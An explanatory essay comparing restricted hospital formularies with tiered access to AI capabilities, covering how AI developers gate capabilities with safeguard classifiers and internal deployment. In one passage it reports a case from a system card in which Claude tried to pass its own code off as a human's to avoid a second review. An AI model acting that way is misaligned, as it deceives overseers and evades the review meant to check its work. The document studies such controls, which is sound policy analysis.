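# Tiered authorization of AI capabilities, modeled on restricted hospital formularies

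## What a restricted hospital formulary is, and what AI developers would restrict

A hospital formulary lists the drugs a hospital has approved and the rules for using each. Staff doctors can order most of these drugs freely. For others, the patient must have a specified illness, the doctor must have a particular permission, or staff must monitor the patient during treatment. Companies that develop large AI models have recently begun to set their own conditions on what their models will do and for whom. The hospital practice is decades older, and researchers have had time to measure its benefits and drawbacks.

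### From order to release

Montefiore Medical Center in New York restricts meropenem, an antibiotic that kills a very wide range of bacteria. Hospitals reserve it for infections that more common antibiotics may fail to cure. Under Montefiore's *Restricted Drugs Policy, Antibiotic Restrictions* (1976), last revised in December 2023, a doctor who wants meropenem for an adult patient during the day must first reach an on-call colleague from infectious diseases or from the antimicrobial stewardship program, the team that oversees antibiotic use. The two discuss which drug suits the patient. If the specialist agrees to meropenem, the specialist enters an approval note in the electronic record or phones the pharmacy. The approval names the patient, the ward, the dose, the route, the frequency, the number of days and the person approving. The pharmacist waits for the approval before verifying the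 order, changing it to match the approval, and sending up the doses. On weekdays, the doctor's team must also get a full infectious-disease consultation within 24 hours of the first dose.

Much of the policy deals with orders that arrive without approval. The pharmacist phones the doctor to explain that approval is required. A doctor who has tried for an hour and cannot reach a specialist may call the pharmacy and ask for two doses to cover the gap. The pharmacist may not send those doses unless the doctor calls back to ask for them. The next morning, the pharmacy lists every such case so that the stewardship team can follow it up. Between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., the pharmacy can supply one or two doses of meropenem without approval. A higher dose, a more frequent dose, a longer course or a switch from tablets to a drip counts as a new order and needs its own approval.

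UCSF's *Restricted Antimicrobials at San Francisco VA (VASF)* sets out a similar process. Junior doctors can order a restricted antibiotic, but the pharmacist will not release it until a specialist approves. Orders placed off hours are filled as single doses and reviewed the next working day. In both hospitals, a doctor can enter any order, but someone else controls whether the drug is released.

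### Four statuses

Meropenem is a restricted drug at Montefiore, which means it is on the formulary but doctors may use it only under stated conditions. Any valid prescriber can order an unrestricted drug without special justification. The hospital does not ordinarily stock drugs that are off the formulary, and doctors may not ordinarily order them. Doctors can get some of these drugs by exception if someone with authority accepts their reason, such as that the patient is allergic to the formulary's alternative or has already failed to improve on it.

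Doctors can often still obtain a drug that is off the hospital's formulary, and it is often off the list because nobody has yet made the case for it. The strictest category in UCSF Health's *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* covers drugs that nobody may order or store in the medical center unless the committee's chair, or a delegate, reviews and approves the request. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), the professional body for hospital pharmacists in the United States, recommends that every formulary have an exception process, because no list can cover every patient's needs. Its guidelines also recommend keeping a record of the requests, so that the hospital can see which unlisted drugs doctors keep asking for.

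Restrictions also apply to particular uses of a drug more than to the drug itself. At Montefiore, a doctor needs approval for ceftriaxone, a common antibiotic, only above two grams a day, and for most adult courses of vancomycin only after 72 hours. UCSF Health treats a restricted drug as non-formulary when a doctor uses it outside its criteria. Restrictions also differ between hospitals. Montefiore's two largest adult sites require approval for piperacillin/tazobactam only in the emergency room and on vascular surgery, while the San Francisco VA requires approval from the stewardship team or intensive care before any dose is dispensed. The drug is the same at both hospitals, so the difference must come from judgments about local patients, bacteria and staff.

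### How a drug gets its status

A hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee makes those judgments. Its doctors, pharmacists and other members decide which drugs are on the formulary and on what conditions. UCSF Health's committee has 15 voting members on two-year terms and meets monthly for just under an hour and a half. Any clinician there, but no drug company representative, may ask it to consider a drug. Members declare their financial interests every year and abstain where they have a conflict. The doctor who champions a request leaves before the committee deliberates and votes on it.

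*ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021) recommends that pharmacists write a monograph when the US Food and Drug Administration approves a new drug that matters to the hospital. The monograph follows a standard format, supports each conclusion with published evidence, and identifies anything that is only opinion. Randomized trials and pooled analyses of trials carry the most weight. Case reports and expert views can fill gaps, and the committee should treat a dossier from the manufacturer "with the utmost caution". The monograph must also include a financial evaluation that counts the cost of giving the drug and testing the patient as well as the purchase price.

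The committee can then reject the drug, admit it, or admit it with restrictions. It can set criteria that the patient must satisfy, limit the drug to one specialty, as many hospitals limit chemotherapy to cancer doctors, or confine it to certain parts of the hospital. Neuromuscular blockers, for example, paralyze the muscles, including those used for breathing. They are safe only where staff can take over the patient's breathing, so a hospital may restrict them to operating rooms and critical care. Staff build the decision into the electronic ordering system, where doctors see it when they prescribe. Six to twelve months later, the hospital checks how doctors have used the drug, especially if misuse or side effects seemed likely. The committee can reopen the decision at any time if new evidence emerges, and it has a faster process for urgent cases, such as a serious new safety warning or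 the first drug for a disease that had none. Montefiore's policy lists 25 revision dates, 14 of them since the start of 2018, which gives some idea of how much upkeep this takes.

Hospital formularies began as lists of drugs, long before they became systems of rules. The American military had one in 1778. Sonnedecker's *Earliest Formulary for a Civilian Hospital, U.S.A* identifies the first civilian one as a rare surgical formulary used at New York Hospital in 1811, which has been overshadowed by the military book and by the hospital's own pharmacopoeia of 1816. Bellevue Hospital in New York set up a therapeutics committee in the mid-1930s, probably the first, according to the historical article *Bellevue Hospital*. In the lecture in the Harvey Whitney Award's *1950 Award Recipient*, a speaker who had trained at the University Hospitals of Cleveland remembered a pharmacy there that stocked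 just three barbiturates and added no new drug without the therapeutics committee's permission. By 1950, the lecture records, a new professional standard required each committee to develop a formulary. In 1965 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, made formularies a condition of payment, and the main accrediting body for hospitals began to require an active committee. Ciccarello and colleagues write that most formularies were still only lists of what the pharmacy stocked. Studies of their clinical and economic value appeared in the 1980s, and the lists grew into systems of rules.

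### Why hospitals restrict

Montefiore gives two reasons for restricting an antibiotic: the drug may be toxic, and careless use breeds resistant bacteria. The ASHP guidelines include cost as another reason. A single restriction can serve all three aims, but a hospital needs different evidence to tell whether it has achieved each one.

If the aim is patient safety, the evidence is side effects, deaths, and delays, since a patient with sepsis can be harmed by waiting hours for an approval. If the aim is to preserve an antibiotic, the hospital has to track how much of the drug it uses and how many of the bacteria it finds are resistant, and it may have to wait years for a result. The people who benefit are mostly future patients, and a patient refused meropenem today may gain nothing. If the aim is to save money, the hospital has to count more than the price of the drug, because a cheaper drug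 that needs more blood tests or a longer stay can cost more overall. Ciccarello and colleagues also call it unreasonable to accept lower quality simply to save money. A fall in meropenem doses would be a success on cost and an encouraging sign on resistance, but it wouldn't show whether sick patients did well.

Some restrictions also aim to ration a drug that is in short supply. *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process at a large academic medical center* (Smith, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis restricted ampicillin/sulbactam only during a shortage. Doctors could start it for up to 24 hours without approval, and only 46% of the orders that stayed within that window met the hospital's criteria, mainly because teams were giving the drug to prevent infection after surgery, which was not an approved use during the shortage. The low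 percentage reflects a failure of rationing and is little evidence that the drug was harming anyone.

### What an AI developer would restrict

A large AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training the model on an enormous amount of text and other data. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. The same weights hold many capabilities because this training does not add skills one at a time, so the developer may learn of some capabilities only by testing the model.

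In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked its model Mythos 5 to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this task, but the model outperformed specialized systems built to work with proteins. The skill is useful for developing gene therapies, but Anthropic warns that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A hospital committee receives a drug's label and its trials for particular illnesses when it reviews the drug, whereas nobody had written an entry for this capability before the test revealed it.

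A developer cannot remove a single skill from a model's weights, so it controls requests instead. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. The two have identical weights but differ in their safeguard classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect requests in a restricted area and block or reroute them. When a classifier detects a Fable 5 request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the release, shows that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tests that don't trigger the classifiers, and about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that do.

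The company can lift these safeguards one area at a time. At launch, the partners who defend critical software got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned a separate program for biologists that would remove the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. This works like a formulary, with areas of capability in place of drugs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, again describes this arrangement, in which one underlying model has safeguards for the general public and organizations can apply for the other version.

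Restricting AI capabilities is closest in aim to restricting antibiotics to limit resistance, because a cyberattack or an engineered virus would hurt people other than the one asking for access. The mechanism is less similar. A pharmacist knows that the drug requested is meropenem and only needs to check for an approval, while a classifier has to infer from the words of a request whether it falls in a restricted area, and it can be wrong. Anthropic at first sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, including harmless ones, and admitted that the safeguards were broader than it wanted. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August, but still barred work that could serve good or bad ends, such as virology and toxicology.

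All of this concerns release, when a developer offers a model to people outside the company. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes several ways it differs from release. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may be able to rewrite the standing instructions that steer a model. The model may be able to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers or start training another model, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do.

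Kwon and Casper confine the term "internal deployment" to systems that only the developing organization can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition and instead counts a model as internally deployed if it carries out privileged tasks inside the lab, such as AI research, safety testing or the upkeep of core systems. The second definition suits a formulary better, because a publicly sold model can do a good deal of damage with write access to the company's training code, and a rule that covered only unreleased models would miss it. Unreleased models matter too. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5 with strong cyberattack abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public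 heard of it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds signs of the same practice with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Opus models.

Requests inside the company may also come from agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. Developers increasingly give work to agents, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 includes a case in which Claude tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. The Montefiore procedure depends on a doctor who answers for the order and a pharmacist who physically has the drug. A developer may have no equivalent of either, so it is unclear whether conditions written for drugs can govern AI capabilities.

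## Restriction by indication and by prescriber

Under a restriction by indication, doctors may order a drug only for the medical reasons, or indications, that the hospital has listed. Under a restriction by prescriber, only doctors with a particular permission, called a prescriber privilege, may order it. For example, if a hospital allows an expensive blood-pressure drug only for patients who did badly on a cheaper one, a professor of cardiology and a newly qualified doctor may order it for the same patients. If the hospital instead allows only cardiologists to order the drug, they may do so regardless of the patient's history.

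### How policies combine the two conditions

University of Toledo Medical Center's *Formulary System* (2023) sets conditions on both the patient and the prescriber. Pharmacists release some restricted drugs only if the patient has a certain laboratory result or has not improved on a preferred drug. For others, the doctor must consult an approved specialty. The categories overlap a little, because the policy's "criteria for use" include both laboratory results and enrollment in a REMS (Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy), which may apply to the prescriber, pharmacist or hospital. A REMS is a US safety program that can make a drug's supply depend on certification, enrollment or tests.

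A pharmacist checking a chemotherapy order may need to know both who wrote it and what it is for. Many cancer drugs also treat other diseases, and under University of Toledo Medical Center's *Ordering of Antineoplastic Agents* (2022), the disease determines who may order them. Only oncologists and doctors training in oncology may prescribe most chemotherapy for cancer, including rituximab, an antibody that destroys certain white blood cells, for lymphoma. Urologists, however, may treat urinary tract cancers locally, for example by putting a drug directly into the bladder. When the disease is not cancer, dermatologists, kidney specialists and rheumatologists may order rituximab, seven services may order cyclophosphamide, and any physician may order methotrexate tablets. The doctor must write any non-cancer indication on the order, because without it the pharmacist could not tell which list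 of doctors applied.

Montefiore Medical Center often lifts a restriction for particular indications. Its doctors normally need a specialist's approval for the antifungal drug micafungin, but not for a low daily dose given to prevent infection after a transplant of donated stem cells. They also need no approval for a single dose of intravenous azithromycin during a Caesarean section. They need approval for the flu drug oseltamivir only if the patient has no positive flu test, if treatment will last more than five days, or if the aim is to prevent flu.

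Hospitals under the same management can write different rules. *Aligning formulary restrictions across a health system* describes a group that found 110 drug restrictions that differed between its sites. The group dropped 17 of them, limited 37 drugs to outpatients and made the rules for the other 56 more similar. The 17 dropped restrictions suggest that some rules stay in place after the reasons for them are gone.

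### Refusals and appeals

At Toledo, the pharmacist checks whether the patient meets the criteria before dispensing a restricted drug, and may skip this step only if the delay would cause immediate harm. If the patient does not qualify, the pharmacist talks to the prescriber. The attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, can then ask a clinical pharmacist or the director of pharmacy to review the case. If that fails, the attending can appeal to the chief medical officer, the chair of the pharmacy and therapeutics committee or the chief of staff, any of whom can override the criteria.

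Toledo does not let doctors appeal a restriction by specialty or training. The policy gives no reason, but a doctor who lacks the right specialty can instead consult the service that has it. An official can reasonably make an exception for an unusual patient, but approval does not give the doctor the missing training. The same reasoning would explain why doctors cannot appeal when the hospital limits a drug to wards with trained staff and monitoring. They can, however, appeal a rule that reserves a drug for outpatients.

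### Fifteen drugs in Oklahoma City

Much of the research on drug restriction concerns antibiotics, but the Oklahoma City Veterans Affairs Medical Center began restricting other drugs by indication in 2003. Doctors had to prescribe a preferred drug first. Anyone who wanted a restricted drug had to write a justification that met the pharmacy and therapeutics committee's criteria, and a pharmacist reviewed it. The first 15 drugs were mainly outpatient medicines, including the blood thinner clopidogrel, gabapentin for epilepsy and nerve pain, insulin glargine for diabetes, and sildenafil (Viagra).

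The restrictions saved an estimated $1.23 million a year, based on the hospital's drug costs per patient before and after they took effect and assuming that prescribing would otherwise have stayed the same. The estimate rises to $1.54 million a year if prescribing would otherwise have followed the trend across the region's veterans' hospitals. Both estimates allow for about $160,000 a year of pharmacy staff time, and the estimated savings amount to 4% to 5% of the outpatient pharmacy's budget. Savings varied greatly between drugs. For one group of blood-pressure drugs and their cheaper alternatives, the before-and-after comparison showed a saving of 57 cents per patient per year, or about $6,600 across 11,649 patients.

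Both totals are probably too high. For drugs with either no preferred substitute or many, the calculation included the fall in the restricted drug's use but did not include what the hospital spent on other drugs instead. It also left out the doctors' time and any extra medical care. For example, patients had to start on an older insulin before they could get insulin glargine. The older insulin controls diabetes about as well but causes more episodes of low blood sugar, and patients who had such episodes could then switch. The study did not count the cost of treating these episodes, or measure whether patients on any of the 15 drugs ended up better or worse.

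The doctors were unenthusiastic about the system. The 92 of 122 active prescribers who answered a survey estimated that a restricted prescription took five to eight minutes longer than an ordinary one. They rated the system's effect on patient care at 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5.5 meant no effect. The seven who used it more than three times a day rated it 3.28. In interviews, most doctors accepted it as a "necessary nuisance" for a hospital on a fixed budget. Some pharmacists felt like police and said that doctors blamed them for refusals. The hospital tried to ease this by reminding doctors that a committee of medical staff had set the criteria and that they could appeal to the chair of the pharmacy and therapeutics committee.

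### How a clinician earns a privilege

Before granting a privilege, a hospital checks the applicant's qualifications and experience, a process called credentialing. Erlanger's *Medical Oncology DOP*, a privilege form, requires board certification in medical oncology, or progress toward it, and current training in basic life support. The applicant must also have treated at least 24 medical oncology patients in the previous 12 months or have just finished specialist training. The hospital could therefore turn down a certified oncologist who had spent the previous two years in a laboratory.

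A hospital can also grant a privilege in part. Under UC San Diego Health's *Management of Antineoplastic Therapy*, a nurse practitioner who wants to order cancer drugs must first write 20 orders under an oncologist's direct supervision, each signed by the oncologist. Even then, the nurse practitioner may continue a treatment but not start one. UCSF's *Management of Chemotherapy (Adult, Peds)* instead requires three months of supervised and cosigned orders. Neither requirement guarantees both time and practice, because a nurse practitioner might write 20 orders within days in a busy clinic, or very few in three months in a quiet one.

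Some privileges cover giving a drug as well as ordering it. BMC Health System's *Chemotherapy Credentialing Packet* (2024) allows only practitioners with the proper privilege and supervised trainees in blood and cancer medicine to inject chemotherapy into the spinal fluid. The team must also hold a time-out, a formal safety check, before each injection, regardless of the practitioner's experience.

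### Drug classes and doctors' ranks in China

Throughout China, the antibiotics a doctor may prescribe depend on the doctor's professional rank. The Ministry of Health's *抗菌药物临床应用管理办法* (2012), or Measures for the Clinical Use of Antibacterial Drugs, took effect in August 2012 and divided antibiotics into three classes.

| Class | Why an antibiotic is in it | Lowest rank that may prescribe it |
|---|---|---|
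| Unrestricted | Long use shows that it is safe and effective, it has little effect on resistance, and it is fairly cheap | Junior |
| Restricted | It is also safe and effective, but has more effect on resistance or costs more | Intermediate |
| Special use | It has serious side effects, bacteria could quickly become resistant, there is little clinical evidence on it, or it is expensive | Senior |

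Provincial health authorities decide which drugs go in each class. The system is still in use. In 2025, the Qinghai Health Commission issued a new list for the province's hospitals (*关于印发青海省三级和二级医疗机构抗菌药物临床应用分级管理目录（2025年版）的通知*). Hospitals there may move a drug to a stricter class but not to a looser one.

The 2012 rules require doctors to pass their hospital's training on antibiotics as well as hold the necessary rank. In *国家卫生健康委办公厅关于持续做好抗菌药物临床应用管理工作的通知* (2019), China's National Health Commission told hospitals not to grant prescribing rights on professional title alone, which suggests that some had been doing so. The hospital must warn a doctor who writes three or more seriously abnormal prescriptions without good reason, and must limit that doctor's right to prescribe the upper two classes. If the doctor continues, the hospital must withdraw the right to prescribe for at least six months.

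The Chinese rules also depend on the indication. Doctors should use unrestricted antibiotics first to prevent infection and to treat mild or local infections. They may use a restricted one for a severe infection, for an infection in a patient with a weakened immune system, or when only a restricted drug will work on the bacteria. Doctors must not use special-use antibiotics in outpatient clinics. On the wards, an expert chosen by the hospital must agree before a senior doctor prescribes one.

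In practice, doctors in Chinese hospitals often prescribe drugs from the upper two classes. *Pattern of Antibiotic Prescriptions in Chinese Children*, a survey of 17 hospitals from 2017 to 2019, found that 53.6% of antibiotic prescriptions were for restricted drugs and 14.5% for special-use ones. In *Patterns of antibiotic administration in Chinese neonates*, the shares for newborns were 56.1% and 21.3%. *A comprehensive point prevalence survey* found that 16 of the 20 antimicrobials most often prescribed in Chinese general hospitals came from the upper two classes. Hospital patients can be very ill, so many of these prescriptions may have been right. But a doctor of intermediate rank can prescribe restricted drugs, the most heavily used class, without anyone else's approval.

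The effect of rank is also hard to isolate in national figures because other measures came with the classes. According to *Changes in Antimicrobial Use Prevalence in China*, authorities limited how many different antibiotics a hospital could stock, published data on antibiotic use, praised doctors who followed the rules and penalized those who broke them.

### A trial of stricter control in a county hospital

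*The impact of pharmacist-led antimicrobial stewardship program on antibiotic use* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compared wards within a 2,200-bed hospital in Jiangyin, in eastern China. In January 2019, one of two liver and gallbladder surgery wards and one of two respiratory wards began a pharmacist-led program. It allowed the top class of antibiotics only for clear indications, and a doctor's position determined which classes that doctor could prescribe. If a doctor lacked the right to prescribe an antibiotic or gave a poor reason for it, the ordering system triggered a review. The other ward of each type continued its usual practice.

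The researchers matched patients by characteristics such as age, sex and diagnosis, which left 196 patients from each surgery ward and 559 from each respiratory ward. They compared March to October 2018 with the same months of 2019 using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the program ward) − (change in the comparison ward)

The method assumes that, without the program, both wards would have changed by the same amount. The table gives the averages. A standard dose is the amount of an antibiotic that a typical adult takes in a day. For the error score, two infection specialists reviewed a sample of records for mistakes such as treatment without a valid indication. A higher score means more or worse mistakes.

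| Measure | Program ward, before | Program ward, after | Comparison ward, before | Comparison ward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: days in hospital | 8.45 | 8.88 | 9.67 | 13.72 |
| Surgery: standard doses per patient | 6.61 | 6.78 | 7.55 | 10.38 |
| Surgery: error score | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.211 | 0.218 |
| Respiratory: standard doses per patient | 18.64 | 17.42 | 14.14 | 16.87 |
| Respiratory: standard doses per patient per day | 2.06 | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.89 |
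| Respiratory: error score | 0.316 | 0.033 | 0.209 | 0.196 |

After statistical adjustment, Wang and colleagues estimated that the program cut the average surgical stay by 3.2 days, antibiotic use by 2.4 standard doses per patient, and the hospital bill by 7,746 yuan. On the respiratory ward, they estimated that it cut antibiotic use by 3.9 standard doses and antibiotic costs by 935 yuan per patient. They found no statistically significant change in antibiotic costs on the surgery ward or in length of stay on the respiratory ward.

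The fall in antibiotic use looks less impressive in the averages. Surgical patients in the program received slightly more antibiotic than before. The estimate is negative only because use in the comparison ward rose by more than a third, while the average stay there grew by four days. In the respiratory wards, too, more than two-thirds of the estimated effect per patient comes from a rise in the comparison ward. If something unrelated kept the comparison patients in hospital longer in 2019, the resulting rise in their antibiotic use would wrongly count as a benefit of the program. The error scores are better evidence, because they dropped sharply in the program wards and hardly moved in the others.

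Even so, the restrictions may have contributed little to the improvement. The pharmacists also reviewed prescriptions every day, joined ward rounds, trained staff, and ran a system of rewards and penalties. Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these measures made the difference. The national rules had also applied since 2012, so they presumably restricted doctors by rank in the comparison wards too. The study therefore mostly tests what a pharmacist can add to existing rules. Doctors in the program still misused powerful antibiotics such as meropenem, the kind of drug the top class is meant to protect. The researchers did not collect data on deaths, repeat infections or resistance.

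### Hard cases

A doctor often has to treat a serious infection before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, and so cannot yet tell whether the patient meets a rule that requires a confirmed diagnosis. Montefiore therefore bases some exemptions on what a doctor can see at the bedside. Its children's emergency room can give one dose of the antiviral drug acyclovir without approval to a baby under eight weeks old with a fever. A child with possible meningitis can have one dose of intravenous vancomycin. Adults on the severe sepsis protocol can have a first dose of several restricted antibiotics. The Chinese rules also let doctors initially choose an antibiotic based on local resistance patterns, but doctors must adjust the treatment when the laboratory results arrive.

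Another difficulty is off-label use, which means giving a drug for a purpose that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. Off-label use can be good medicine, and Zangardi, Kim and Blouin (2018), in *Evaluation of the Role of Clinical Pharmacists in the Review and Approval*, note that it accounts for up to half of cancer drug use. Oklahoma City banned off-label use of the restricted drugs. Toledo generally treats an off-label outpatient prescription as a request for a non-formulary drug. For patients in the hospital, two pharmacists, or a pharmacist and a manager, can require the same review if the use is not accepted practice. A pharmacist then compares the drug with the alternatives. If the drug is safer and more effective and costs less than $100 for the course, the pharmacy orders it. If not, the pharmacist takes the case to the pharmacy director or the attending physician,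 and a dispute can go to the same three officials who hear other appeals.

Massachusetts General Hospital reviews infused and injected cancer treatments case by case when they fall outside the hospital's approved regimens. The clinical director for that type of cancer and a specialist pharmacist assess each request. Zangardi and colleagues examined 133 requests from eight months of 2015, nearly all for patients whose cancer was advanced, had returned or had resisted treatment. Pharmacists reviewed 99% of the requests before the first dose. The median time to approval was one day and the longest was 42, which suggests that a hospital can review unusual treatments without holding up most patients. Only 72% of the requests followed the policy fully, mostly because doctors sent them in late, and 8% came with no published example of the proposed use. The researchers did not set out to measure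 how many requests were refused or what happened to the patients, so it is hard to tell whether the reviews improved treatment.

Restriction by prescriber is hard to apply at night, when the only doctor on a ward may be a junior one without the privilege. UCLA's *Antimicrobial Formulary and Restriction Status* lets the pharmacist supply a restricted antibiotic after 10 p.m., but only enough to last until 10 the next morning. The doctor who ordered it must then contact a specialist for approval, but may have gone home by then, leaving a colleague to defend the choice. A Chinese children's hospital described in *Effect of Financially Punished Audit and Feedback in a Pediatric Setting* releases both upper classes of antibiotic between midnight and 8 a.m., pending a review in the morning. Montefiore requires a specialist's approval at any hour for about two dozen drugs, so a specialist must be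 available all night.

China's national rules let a doctor prescribe above rank in an emergency, such as when a patient is close to death. The doctor must record the indication in detail and complete the paperwork within 24 hours. The Chinese Hospital Association's *Pharmacy administration and Pharmacy practice in Healthcare institutions* (2023) limits emergency use of special-use antibiotics to 24 hours, after which a doctor with the right privilege must complete the prescription. It allows emergency use if the patient has a severe infection, if the patient has an infection and a weakened immune system, or if tests show that only a special-use antibiotic will work.

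A senior doctor may also prescribe outside his or her field of expertise. China's ranks do little to prevent this, because a senior surgeon can hold the same prescribing rights as a senior specialist in infectious diseases. The expert consultation for special-use antibiotics makes up for this, but the restricted class has no such safeguard. In the surgery wards that Wang and colleagues studied, the most common mistake was continuing an antibiotic for too long. Toledo's chemotherapy rules restrict orders by specialty, so a rheumatologist cannot order rituximab for lymphoma. But the rules do not match each specialty to its own diseases, so their wording does not stop a kidney specialist from ordering rituximab for arthritis, although the pharmacist might notice the mismatch from the indication on the order.

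### What a pharmacist can check

A doctor's privileges are easy to verify because the hospital granted them and keeps the record. The Chinese Hospital Association's standard requires pharmacists to check a doctor's right to prescribe each class of antibiotic. But the hospital cannot tell from the record whether the doctor is making a good decision today. For example, Erlanger can count the 24 patients an oncologist treated last year, but it has to trust the oncologist's judgment about the next one.

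Some indications are easier to verify than others. If a rule depends on a flu test, the patient's age or a previous prescription, the pharmacist can check a record that usually comes from someone other than the prescriber. A diagnosis normally comes from the doctor who wants the drug. The pharmacist can check that the diagnosis is on the hospital's list but has not examined the patient, so a doctor could enter a false one. Errors can also occur when the doctor is honest. The ordering system at Massachusetts General grouped the many types of non-Hodgkin lymphoma together, so an unusual treatment for one type could look like an approved treatment for another and escape review.

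Requiring both an approved indication and an approved prescriber makes some false claims less likely to succeed. At Toledo, a dermatologist could not get rituximab by writing "lymphoma" on the order, because only an oncologist may prescribe it for that disease. The same dermatologist could still name a skin disease the patient did not have, and the pharmacist would see an approved specialty and a plausible reason.

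## Restriction by required monitoring

Some restrictions allow a drug only while someone monitors the patient for a particular harm. A pharmacist normally checks the indication or the prescriber's privileges once, when the order arrives, but monitoring has to continue for as long as the drug can do damage, which may be years.

The simplest way to guarantee monitoring inside a hospital is to limit where staff may give the drug, as University of Toledo Medical Center does. The pharmacist then mainly needs to know which ward the patient is on. But ward staff cannot monitor a patient who has gone home with a month's supply of tablets, so for some drugs with serious risks, the United States runs REMS programs that also apply outside the hospital.

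### Who has to do what

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required REMS programs under a 2007 law. According to a 2020 review by HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general's office, the FDA sets the requirements and manufacturers must build and run the programs. Companies that make versions of the same drug can share a program. The three programs in the table cover an antipsychotic, an acne drug and a group of opioid painkillers. The table gives the main rules for outpatients, though people did not always follow them.

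| | Clozapine, until June 2025 | Isotretinoin | Fast-acting fentanyl, since December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Loss of infection-fighting white blood cells | Birth defects | Fatal slowing of the breath in patients not used to opioids |
| Prescriber | Trained and certified | Certified | Certified |
| Pharmacy | Trained and certified | Certified | Certified |
| Patient | Enrolled | Enrolled, with signed consent | Enrolled in a registry |
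| Check | Blood count weekly for six months, every two weeks until one year, then monthly | Monthly pregnancy test, if the patient can become pregnant | Proof of opioid tolerance with every prescription |

Required monitoring can either control the supply of a drug or only record results. In the first case, the pharmacy may not dispense the next pack until an acceptable result arrives. In the second, the pharmacy dispenses the drug regardless and someone files the result. Hospitals rely on records for audit and feedback, in which a reviewer looks at a prescription after treatment has begun, and AI developers rely on them when they make data retention a condition of access. Withholding a drug until a result arrives can prevent harm to the patient, but it can also deny the drug to someone who needs it. Records have either effect only if someone reads them and acts on them.

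### Clozapine and blood counts

Clozapine is the only drug approved in the United States for schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. In the trial that supported its approval, 30% of patients responded to clozapine within six weeks, compared with 4% on another antipsychotic. But clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, in which neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, fall below 500 per microliter of blood. According to FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, about 1.3% of patients were expected to develop the condition within a year when the drug was approved in 1989, and 35% of the 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986 had been fatal. Regular blood tests can detect the fall before an infection takes hold, so the manufacturer had to limit each supply and make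 it conditional on a weekly blood test.

The tests also provided data on when the danger was greatest. By 1997, the manufacturer, Novartis, had data on 96,821 American patients. It found 8.6 cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years in the first six months of treatment, where a patient-year is one patient treated for one year. The rate fell to 0.7 between six months and two years, and to 0.2 after three and a half years. Even the last figure is dozens of times the rate in the general population, which is 3 to 7 cases per million. The FDA's advisers recommended making the tests optional after a year, but the agency only reduced their frequency. In 1998 it allowed a test every two weeks after the first six months, and in 2005 one every four weeks after a year of normal counts.

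In 2015 the FDA lowered the neutrophil counts at which doctors had to interrupt treatment, and let them restart the drug in patients who had recovered from severe neutropenia. It also set separate limits for people with benign ethnic neutropenia, a harmless tendency toward low counts that affects 20% to 50% of people of African descent. The old limits had kept many Black patients off the drug for no medical reason.

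The same year, the FDA merged six manufacturers' programs into one. The new computer system was meant to refuse clozapine to any patient without a recent blood count, which meant one from the past seven days for patients tested weekly. The FDA never enforced this rule. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that enforcing it would deny the drug to 52% of patients, though some of them had probably been tested and their doctors had not entered the results. For several years the system instead required at least one count on file, however old, and the latest count had to be acceptable unless the doctor chose to continue treatment anyway. After a change of contractor in November 2021 caused new disruption, the FDA stopped enforcing that requirement too. In a correction to its briefing, FDA (2024) reported that exceptions built into the system had let 64,208 patients get clozapine when the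 program's conditions were not all met.

The lapse in enforcement let the FDA see how doctors behaved when a missing test did not stop the supply. They still tested patients, but less often than the label recommends. In two studies of insurance claims, new patients had a median of 2.1 and 3.1 tests a month during the first six months, instead of about four. No more than 10% of treatment episodes matched the schedule exactly, and only about 63% of patients had a count in the month before they started. When counts did fall, doctors' actions suggested that they understood the risk. The FDA's studies found very few deaths from neutropenia. According to a summary of 13 studies the agency reviewed, published in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, about 1% of users developed severe neutropenia, and up to 6% of those cases were fatal.

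This is good evidence that a strict gate was unnecessary in American practice in 2024. It is much weaker evidence that the tests were unnecessary, because most patients in these studies still had some testing. Comparing with the 35% death rate of the 1980s also requires caution, because hospitals have become better at treating neutropenia and the early figure came from reported cases, which may have been the worst ones. The FDA concluded that the underlying risk had not changed and that frequent blood counts were still needed.

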